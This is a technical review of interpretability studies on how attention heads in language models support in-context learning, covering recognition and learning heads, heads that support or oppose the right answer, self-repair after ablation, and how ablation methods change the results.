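The few-shot test may favour function-vector heads because the study replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated. A head that contributes earlier in the prompt, for example by preparing the representations of the examples, would look unimportant. The function-vector score also measures a head's effect at the last token, so the test removes the same contribution that makes those heads rank high.

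To see where each kind of head matters in ordinary text, the study replaced the outputs of 9% of the heads at every position (about 51 of the 576 in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model). It then measured the increase in loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did. The increase from removing function-vector heads then stayed roughly level, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing.

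The table of invented losses shows essentially this pattern. Subtracting one loss from another cancels a roughly constant increase but not a growing one. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads late in the text, even though removing induction heads changed token-loss difference more. Function-vector heads also mattered near the start of a text, where there is little to learn from, so their role is probably not limited to worked examples. The vectors from Todd's group also worked in ordinary sentences, which suggests the same.

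In the grown and looped models, the damage from removing induction heads increased and eventually exceeded the damage from removing function-vector heads. When the study removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads also hurt few-shot performance more in these models than in the ordinary one. Duplication is a plausible reason in the grown model, where ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were strong before the first duplication. The relative importance of the two kinds of head thus depends partly on how a model acquires its layers, even when the training text is the same.

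## Heads with different and opposed roles in the same task

A model that has to label film reviews "positive" or "negative" can fail by choosing the wrong label or by answering with a word that isn't a label. Few-shot accuracy counts both as errors. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, measured the two errors separately and found that they depend on largely different attention heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, by Han-yu Wang, divides important heads by whether they make the right answer more or less probable. Removing either kind alone has a clear effect, but removing both together can leave a model's average preference for the right answer unchanged.

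### Finding the labels and choosing between them

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the distinction between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already learned in training, which can work even if the examples have wrong labels. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. In tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave fair accuracy but did not improve with model size or more examples, whereas learning improved with both.

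Yang and colleagues use narrower definitions. Recognition means finding out which labels are possible, and learning means working out which of them fits the input. To find the heads responsible for each, they look at what every head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

A model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the stream's final vector and a fixed vector $u$ that belongs to the token. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The $u$ vectors of the labels span a subspace, which for two labels is a plane. If $a$ is a head's output, $Pa$ is its projection onto this subspace and $y$ is the right label, the recognition score $R$ and the learning score $L$ are

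$$R = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad L = \frac{1}{R}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a \cdot (u_y - u_{y'}).$$

$R$ is the length of the projection of the head's output onto the label subspace. $L$ is the lead that the head gives the right label over the wrong ones, divided by $R$. With two labels, $L$ depends only on the projection's direction, and it is highest when the projection points from the wrong label's vector towards the right one's.

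Suppose the right answer is "positive" and, in the plane of the labels, $u$ is (1, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1) for "negative". The table lists the part of each head's output that lies in that plane.

| Head | Output in the plane | Recognition score | Lead for "positive" | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| C | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 2 | 0.63 |
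| D | (−3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |

Head A makes both labels more probable without favouring either, so it has a high recognition score and a learning score of zero. Head B only changes how probable the labels are relative to each other.

Head C gives the right label the same lead as B but has less than half its learning score, because C also raises both labels. A head with the output (0.01, −0.01) would have the same learning score as B. Dividing by $R$ therefore pushes the recognition and learning rankings apart, so the small overlap that Yang and colleagues found between recognition heads and learning heads is weak evidence that the model itself separates the two jobs. Head D lowers both labels, yet its recognition score equals A's, because that score is a length and can't be negative.

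Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method, picking the heads that raise the right label's logit the most, but it mainly selected heads that raise the logits of all the labels. A loss of task learning should leave the model guessing among the labels, and removing these heads did not have that effect.

### Removing 3% of the heads

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, including SST-2, SUBJ and RTE, with eight examples per prompt. They ran the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, with weights rounded to 4 bits. They ranked the heads separately for each dataset on 50 prompts and removed the top 3% by each score, which is about 30 heads in Llama-3-8B. Besides accuracy, they measured the share of answers that were one of the task's labels, whether or not it was the correct one, which sets an upper limit on accuracy.

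In Llama-3-8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of valid answers from nearly 100% to about 20%, averaged over the datasets. This left the model's accuracy below the 40.5% average expected from guessing among the labels. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid answers by only about 10%. The five other models showed the same contrast.

The contrast also held when Yang and colleagues removed between 1% and 10% of the heads. The effects grew gradually, so neither role seems to depend on only a few heads.

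How much recognition heads seem to matter depends on how a study scores answers. If removing them lowers both labels' logits equally, the model may answer with some other word, which counts as an error here. For OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues only checked which of the offered answers was most probable, which an equal drop would not change. But they ranked heads by the loss on the right answer, which also depends on the logits of all other words, so their ranking may have kept recognition heads that weren't needed for accuracy on their test.

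The scoring also affects what the examples in a prompt appear to contribute. Without examples, the two Qwen models in this study got a little over 20% of the answers right and the other models got considerably fewer, all well below what guessing among the labels would achieve. Much of the ICL benefit in this setting must therefore come from showing the model which words to answer with. When Yang and colleagues added the recognition heads' average outputs to Llama-3-8B's residual stream on prompts without examples, accuracy rose to about the level it reached with eight examples. Adding the learning heads' outputs helped much less, except in the Qwen models.

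In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the top recognition heads are in layer 26 on average and the top learning heads in layer 17. This order seems backwards, because the heads that choose between labels come before the heads that identify what the labels are. Yang and colleagues explain it by tracking the logits that each layer's vectors would produce. The right label has a higher logit than the wrong ones after only a few layers, while the labels as a group surpass unrelated words much later.

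That account fits their definitions, but the recognition score counts only what a head writes directly towards the label vectors. An early head that identifies the label set and passes it to later heads would score low. The top recognition heads may be writing labels into the output that earlier parts of the model have already recognised.

### Induction heads and recognition heads

Yang and colleagues also ranked the heads by how strongly they acted as induction heads and compared the three rankings. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% mark for recognition but only at the 50% mark for learning, the same as randomly chosen heads would. Removing the top 3% of induction heads did much the same damage as removing recognition heads. The model mostly stopped answering with labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute to in-context learning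 mainly through recognition.

Their induction score is the attention that a head gives to the examples' labels from the last token of the prompt, not the prefix-matching score on random text. Any head that attends strongly to the labels therefore scores well, whether or not it matches repeated tokens. Recognition heads also attend to these labels, so some overlap is expected.

Yang and colleagues also describe induction heads as a subset of recognition heads, which is an overstatement. In Llama-3-8B, the top 3% of induction heads are in layer 17 on average, nine layers before the recognition heads, and the two groups overlap mostly in the deeper layers.

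The letter tasks suggest the opposite. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, removing the top 3% of induction heads left Llama-3-8B about as accurate as guessing between "Foo" and "Bar". In Doan and colleagues' version, accuracy rose on random strings but collapsed on patterned ones. In both cases the model seems to have had trouble choosing between the labels, since a model that had lost track of them would have done badly on every string.

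The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model learns in training what a good review is, so it needs the examples mainly to show which words to use. Training doesn't teach it which letter patterns count as "Foo", so it must compare the new string with the examples. If so, the same induction heads could matter for recognition on one task and for learning on another.

### From film reviews to other datasets

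Recognition heads were much more alike across datasets than learning heads were. To test whether they were interchangeable, Yang and colleagues ranked the heads on SST-2, removed the top 3% of recognition heads, and ran the models on the other six datasets.

In the three Llama models, this brought accuracy and the share of valid answers close to zero on MR, RTE and CB, and reduced them less on TREC and SNLI. The effects in the Qwen models were similar but weaker. Yi-34B showed a large drop on SNLI rather than MR.

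MR contains film reviews with the same two labels as SST-2, so the result there isn't surprising. RTE is a better test because its labels are different ("true" and "false"). But labels don't explain everything, since the Llama models nearly always failed on CB and did better on SNLI, even though both datasets use the labels "true", "maybe" and "false" and the same prompt layout.

A prompt that combines two tasks gave a similar result. In "France, big → Paris, small", the model has to name a capital and then give an antonym. The heads' recognition scores for the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.30 for their learning scores. Removing the recognition heads found for one half also damaged the other half, while removing the learning heads did little damage to the other half.

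However, when Yang and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", removing the recognition heads found with the ordinary labels had little effect. A general mechanism for finding the labels in a prompt should have worked on digits too, so these heads seem to be shared only among tasks whose answers are ordinary words.

### Whether learning heads learn from the examples

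Learning heads attend mostly to the input the model has to label and much less to the examples' labels. A head that attends only to the review being labelled can favour "positive" because the review is enthusiastic, without having learned anything from the examples.

Yang and colleagues tested the role of these heads by changing the examples. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI", removing the learning heads made almost no difference. When the labels were digits, removing the heads did about as much damage as usual. Training doesn't determine whether a good review is labeled 0 or 1, so this is the best evidence that the heads take part in learning a new mapping. But the heads might only supply the review's sentiment, while other parts of the model match that sentiment with a digit.

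They also swapped the labels, so that good reviews were labelled "negative". Removing the learning heads then raised accuracy. Yang and colleagues explain that these heads capture the original mapping, which the swap makes invalid. If accuracy was measured against the swapped labels, the heads were pushing the model towards the usual answer despite the examples, and "learning" is the wrong word for what they do. If it was measured against the original labels, the heads had learned the swapped rule, and removing them undid that learning.

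A follow-up, *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026), has the same difficulty. It splits the average change that examples or an instruction make to a model's residual stream into a recognition part, a learning part and a remainder. Adjusting the strengths of the first two parts gave better accuracy than the original vector in most tests. Random directions sometimes helped too, but less reliably.

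With two labels, the learning part is a multiple of $u_{\text{positive}} - u_{\text{negative}}$ and is the same for every review. Its direct effect is to push all answers towards one label. Adjusting it could correct a model's bias towards "positive" or "negative", but the learning part alone can't distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

### Writers and cancellers

Head D in the example lowers the logits of both labels but has the same recognition score as a head that raises them. Wang kept the sign and asked whether each head supports or opposes the right answer. The main experiments use Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and prompts such as this one:

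```
3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,
```

Here, a pair gets the label A if its sum is above 7, so the answer is A. The "hierarchical" task uses this rule or one of three others: the first number is above 3, the second number is above 3, or the two are equal. In the "modular" task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Four examples don't always determine the rule. The four above also fit the rule that the second number is above 3, which gives the answer B. Even a perfect learner would sometimes have to guess, which may partly explain why the intact models scored only 55% to 61%, when guessing gives 50%.

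The outcome measure is the contrast, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Wang assigned the roles in three steps:

1. On 192 prompts, calculate how much each head's output directly raises or lowers the contrast. Keep the heads whose contribution stands out from what shuffled labels produce, along with those that have the largest contributions in either direction.
2. Take 200 pairs of prompts that end in the same question but follow different rules. Swap one head's output between the two prompts while holding later parts fixed, and measure how much of the total change in contrast the swap accounts for.
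3. Call a head a writer if it accounts for at least +5% of the change, and a canceller if it accounts for −5% or less. Leave out the rest.

For example, suppose switching the rule changes the contrast by 1.6 nats. A head that directly contributes 0.16 nats in the same direction has an effect of +10% and is a writer, while a head that contributes 0.16 nats in the opposite direction has an effect of −10% and is a canceller.

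Wang then tested the roles on 500 new pairs of prompts by setting the heads' outputs to zero. The table shows the change in contrast, in nats, and how removing the cancellers affected accuracy.

| Task and model | Writers / cancellers | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy, intact | Change without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 8 / 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 55% | +7 points |
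| Hierarchical, 1B | 9 / 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 58% | +2 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10 / 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 61% | +5 |
| Modular, 410M | 8 / 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 56% | +3 |
| Modular, 1B | 8 / 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 55% | +4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11 / 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56% | +4 |

Removing the cancellers made the right label more probable in every case. A gain of 0.29 nats would raise the right label's probability from 50% to 57%. Only the accuracy gain in the first row is clearly larger than chance would explain, although six gains out of six would be unlikely if the removals had no effect.

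Some of this pattern is automatic, because any set of heads divided by the sign of their effect will tend to show opposite effects that partly cancel. When Wang randomly selected other heads with smaller effects and divided them in the same way, 77% of the selections also passed the test for partial cancellation. A more informative test is whether roles assigned on one set of prompts predict the effects on another. Wang checked this by randomly reassigning the roles among the same heads 10,000 times. In five of the six cases, the effects of removing the two groups differed more under the true roles than under at least 95% of the random ones. The exception was the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the modular task.

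The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of the prompt. Writers give 34% to 52% of their attention to the examples' labels. Cancellers give these labels 9 to 17 percentage points less and attend more to commas and spaces. Because the roles were assigned without using attention, this is independent evidence of a real difference.

### A group that seems to do nothing

In Pythia-410M on the hierarchical task, removing all 14 heads together did not change the average contrast, although eight of them supported the right answer and six opposed it. Testing only the whole group would lead to the wrong conclusion that the model didn't use these heads. Removing a group can have no net effect either because its members do little or because their large effects cancel out.

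These opposed effects already exist in the intact model, whereas self-repair begins only after a removal. When zeros replaced the removed heads' outputs, the effect of removing both kinds of head together was always within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects, so the two kinds seem to act independently.

The exact balance in Pythia-410M depends on how the heads are removed. When their outputs were replaced with averages instead of zeros, removing the writers changed the contrast by −0.34, removing the cancellers by +0.29, and removing both by −0.17. With averages, the sum of the separate effects is also further from the effect of removing both. For the 1-billion-parameter model on the hierarchical task, the separate effects sum to −0.16, but removing both kinds changed the contrast by −0.34.

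Near-perfect cancellation also occurred with averages in several other models, which Wang tested on 200 prompts each:

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, Pythia-2.8B | −0.30 | +0.28 | +0.01 |
| Hierarchical, Pythia-6.9B | −0.15 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Modular, Pythia-2.8B | −0.20 | +0.19 | +0.01 |
| Modular, GPT-2-medium | −0.33 | +0.38 | +0.03 |

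The balance was less close in Qwen2.5-7B, where removing both kinds of head raised the contrast by 0.10, almost as much as removing the cancellers alone (0.12). The effects of removing each kind alone had the expected signs in all nine additional tests, but they were smaller in most of the larger models.

When their averages replace the writers' outputs, accuracy is much less convincing than the contrast. In another test on 200 prompts, this replacement lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points on the hierarchical task, as expected, but raised it by 6 to 8.5 points on the modular task. The intact models scored 48% to 52% on those modular prompts, so they weren't solving the task.

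Heads with opposing effects can also hide each other's influence in other removal experiments. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads, while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, did no more harm than removing random heads. That could mean the removed heads did little, or that some helped and others hurt. There is no particular reason to suspect the second explanation, since cancellers overlapped with the strongest induction heads no more than expected by chance. Separating the induction heads that help from those that hurt would settle the question.

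This problem is less likely to affect the flat accuracy curves for OPT-66B, because Bansal and colleagues ranked heads with strong effects higher, whether those effects were helpful or harmful. The removed heads could still have included individually weak ones whose opposing effects cancelled out.

A ranking that ignores the sign of each head's effect can also mislead readers about the heads it selects. Wang ranked the heads in each model by the size of the effect of replacing their outputs with averages. On the hierarchical task, the top 20 included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. Wang presents this as a flaw in the usual way of finding function-vector heads, but Todd and colleagues' function-vector score has a sign, so the criticism applies only to studies that discard it.

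### Roles that change with the task

"Writer" and "canceller" describe what a head does on a particular task. The roles mostly carried over between the two number tasks. Wang also removed the heads found in Pythia-410M while the model gave antonyms or named capitals. In three of four combinations, the effects kept their signs, though one was close to zero. In the fourth, the hierarchical task's six cancellers, which had opposed the right label, supported the right antonym. Removing them lowered its logit by 1.56, three times as much as removing the eight writers did.

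Wang's explanation, that cancellers suppress the labels shown in the examples, could work. In the number tasks, the right answer is always A or B and has usually appeared already, so suppressing earlier labels can hurt it. In the antonym task, the earlier answers are normally wrong for the new word, so suppressing them can make the right one more likely. This makes more sense than the paper's claim that the head helps on antonyms because the label shown is the answer. If it were, suppressing it would do harm.

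The evidence for this comes mainly from head 5 in layer 11, counting from zero. Removing it alone lowered the contrast on antonyms by only 0.07 nats, so most of the drop from removing all six cancellers must involve the other heads.

Other studies have also found heads that make the right answer less likely. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examined the points in multi-step reasoning problems where models tend to go wrong. The ten heads whose removal most increased the right token's probability were the same ten that contributed most to wrong predictions. Removing them let the model correct some of its errors, apparently using the same heads it used when it was right from the start.

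However, an increase in accuracy after removing a head isn't enough to identify that head as an opponent. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by its estimated contribution to a prediction, positive or negative. On one task, a 15-billion-parameter model gained up to 271 correct predictions from zeroing a few heads with the most positive or the most negative scores. Zeroing more of them made every previously correct prediction wrong. If removing supposed supporters can help as much as removing supposed opponents, the gain may come from a broader disturbance to the model, such as a shift in which answers it tends to give.

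## How other parts of the model respond to a removal

A removal can leave a model's answers unchanged because the removed heads had opposing effects. The answers can also stay the same because other parts already supply the same information (redundancy) or because the remaining parts change what they contribute (self-repair). Researchers have studied self-repair mostly on tasks where a model recalls a fact or predicts a name, and much less on prompts with solved examples.

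### Two heads that can each supply the answer

Suppose four heads determine how far the right answer leads the wrong one. Heads A and B each write a signal of strength 4, and a feed-forward block turns the total into a lead of at most 3. Head C adds 0.5 directly, and head D adds nothing. The lead is then

$$\min(3,\; a+b) + c + d = \min(3,\; 4+4) + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5.$$

| Heads removed | Lead |
|---|---|
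| None | 3.5 |
| A | 3.5 |
| B | 3.5 |
| C | 3.0 |
| D | 3.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 |

Removing one head at a time gives A, B and the useless head D an importance of 0, and gives C 0.5. Gradients give the same scores, because the signals add up to 8 and a small change to either one leaves the block's output at 3. A procedure that removes the lowest-scoring heads first would remove A, B and D and keep C, leaving a lead of 0.5. Keeping only B would leave a lead of 3.

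Scoring the heads again after each step helps if the score comes from actual removals. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the lead by 3 points. But B's gradient score is still 0, because its signal of 4 is above the limit even without A. So rescoring with gradients would not always have protected pairs like this in OPT-66B.

Removing one head at a time can also miss heads that are not interchangeable. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some of the answers, but 85.5% of those answers did not change when any one of the 21 was removed alone. Each head still shifted the model's preference a little, so a measure based on logits would detect its effect, though no such measure would detect A or B in the example above. The figure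 was only 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 alternatives for each.

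One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own vector raises the logit of the model's top answer when everything after it stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a removal also deprives later layers of information, which should make the total effect at least as large.

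When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 compensated by raising the answer's logit more than it had before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal.

For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an experimenter removed a layer that directly adds 2 to a logit, the layer would then seem to add only 0.6.

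Earlier work on GPT-2 suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. This model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks a layer, which would favour models that still work without that layer, but they did not test this.

### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

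Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead and used ordinary text rather than factual statements. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

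Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model performed better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Let $S$ be the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it. If no other part responds, the change in the logit is

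$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head added 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalisation has made up for more than half of the loss, although no head or feed-forward block changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide.

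Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in the last feed-forward block that normally oppose a head's output and oppose it less once the head is gone. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per block, the most helpful neuron alone made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens tested. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single, clear explanation.

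### Finding the heads that take over

A head that matters only after others are removed can be found only by removing those others first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used this approach on GPT-2-small with sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads contribute heavily to predicting "Mary". Removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads increase their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

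Gong and colleagues looked for backups without knowing them in advance by removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them. They then ranked the heads by how much larger the effect of removal was without the main heads. This ranking put a backup above a randomly chosen head that wasn't a backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model, 60% for ordinary single removals and 50% for guessing.

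The backups did not respond to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the success rate fell to 40%. They also removed the main heads while holding the eight backups at their usual outputs, and the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was supporting the answer.

Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model can fail to separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. They construct a case in which the two have the same output, gradient and effect when removed, so any score based on these quantities is the same for both.

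### Repair as opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that the remaining parts of the model mostly keep doing what they did before a removal, although the word "repair" suggests that they change their behaviour. A part that counteracts a signal will counteract it less when the signal weakens, which looks like compensation for the removal.

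Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, with no examples in the prompt. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

Instead of only deleting these core neurons, the experiment set them to a range of values. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to $v$ gives the dose

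$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two, where it pushes the model toward neither verdict.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later units contributed to the right verdict. These units were single neurons or other directions in the weights. Between −1 and +1, each contribution followed roughly a straight line,

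$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants for the unit (the full version allows a different $c$ for true and false statements). Suppose $c = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.6$. The unit contributes −0.4 in the intact model, 0.2 at dose 0 and 0.8 at dose −1. An experimenter who saw only the first and last values might conclude that an opponent had turned into a backup. In fact the unit's response to the core neuron stayed the same throughout, and only the neuron's signal changed.

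Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, as in the example. The other 16 had positive slopes, so they contribute less as the core signal weakens, which adds to the damage. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the results at −½ and +½, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. A unit that switched on only once the signal was gone would have stayed flat and then risen. The size of the slopes correlated at 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the core neuron's output lined up with the unit's input weights. The researchers calculated this alignment without running the model.

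This is good evidence for the task Ahmad and colleagues tested, but they tested only one, and it had a one-word answer. The response also stops being linear beyond a dose of −1, where it levels off. They chose units whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes could be very different among other units. They also accept that some parts may be dormant until another part is removed.

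Their account can explain at least some of the known backups. They tested ten heads in GPT-2-small on name prediction, and the seven that followed the law all had negative slopes. A head with a negative slope can still support the answer in the intact model. For example, with $c = 1.2$ and $\gamma = -0.6$, a head contributes 0.6 normally and 1.2 at dose 0. Similarly, the combined contribution of the eight backups in Gong's experiment was positive before the removal and grew after it.

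Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The results probably differ because the interventions did. Moving a neuron between two values it normally takes doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage to name prediction six Pythia models could offset. They removed heads that retrieve the right name until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits in each model. They then repeated the removal while holding the backup heads at their usual outputs, and again while also holding the suppressing heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to give.

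The table shows how far the right name's lead fell in five of the models. A negative number means that the lead grew.

| Model | Direct loss | Fall in lead | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
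| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two smallest models made up for the whole loss, while the largest made up for only about a third. In the smallest model, most of the repair came from suppressing heads becoming less active in their suppression, as expected from Ahmad's account. These heads reduced the lead by 1.1 logits in the intact 410-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 in the intact 12-billion-parameter model, so the larger model had much less suppression to reduce.

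Backup heads still mattered in the largest model, where holding them at their old outputs caused a further loss of 0.30 logits. The backup response was also spread across more heads, with 90% of it coming from one head in Pythia-1B but from 34 in Pythia-12B. The numbers for Pythia-2.8B need some caution because the fall was twice the direct loss, which suggests that holding heads at their old outputs also disrupted later computation.

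If the trend continued beyond 12 billion parameters, self-repair would hide less of the damage in a model the size of OPT-66B, but that is a long extrapolation from one narrow task.

### Why replacement values can disagree

The dose scale also helps explain why zero, mean and resample ablation can give different results for the same component. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and averages 5 over the whole dataset. The midpoint is 4, which gives these doses:

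| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Setting the neuron to zero removes the difference between the two statements, but it also pushes both verdicts strongly towards "false". On the false statement, this makes the signal for the right verdict twice as strong as normal. Resampling is equally likely to leave the neuron unchanged or reverse its signal. Mean ablation is the mildest choice here, but when a neuron's activations on the two statements are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose. Doses from mean ablation reached 5.1 in Ahmad's data.

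The amount of apparent repair depends on the ablation method. On the true statement, the unit with a slope of −0.6 would raise its contribution by 0.3 after mean ablation and by either 0 or 1.2 after resampling.

One way to control how much a removal disturbs the model is to take the replacement from a matched prompt. For name prediction, this means running the model on the same sentence with other names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Heimersheim and Nanda both recommend such replacements. Li and Janson used them to produce a reference ranking of the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2-small by importance. The ranking produced by replacing outputs with zeros had a correlation of only 0.59 with this reference. The correlation was about 0.83 for both means and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation, their method of searching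 for the constant that does the least harm.

Matched prompts are an imperfect standard because they share most of their words with the originals, so the replacement can still carry useful information. Someone also has to design a suitable matched prompt for each task. For few-shot prompts, a natural choice would be the same prompt with shuffled labels. Optimal ablation needs no matched prompt and is included in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models.

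Replacing a part's output with zeros can also strongly change the size of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could raise the right token's logit even when the head had been helping. They suggest avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation fixed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* reports that a reduced model must keep more of its parts to perform well when zeros, rather than averages, replace the removed ones.

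Yin and Steinhardt repeated their removals, replacing each head's output with zeros and, separately, with the output of another, randomly chosen head. The replacement value is therefore unlikely to explain why function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads. But this check doesn't rule out self-repair, which can follow any of these replacements.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Even an accurate measurement of a part's effect may not show where to change the model. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this with factual recall in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Earlier researchers had located facts by corrupting the subject's name in a prompt, then restoring the normal values at one layer to see which layer brought back the right answer. Hase and colleagues found that the results did not predict in which layer editing the weights would best change the fact.

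One possible reason is that information about a fact passes through many layers, so an edit can take effect at several points. Similarly, even if removing a group of heads destroys a model's ability to learn from examples, changing those heads may not be the best way to improve that ability.

### Tests with examples in the prompt

Most of this evidence concerns factual recall or name prediction. Predicting "Mary" requires information from the prompt, but the prompt contains no solved examples. No one appears to have measured self-repair in a large model on ordinary few-shot prompts.

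The most direct test of redundancy used a very small model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Each prompt showed two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a third image that matched one of them. The model had to give the label of the matching image, which it could learn only from the prompt, and it was right 99.99% of the time.

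Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have made every head look nearly unnecessary, as with A and B in the example.

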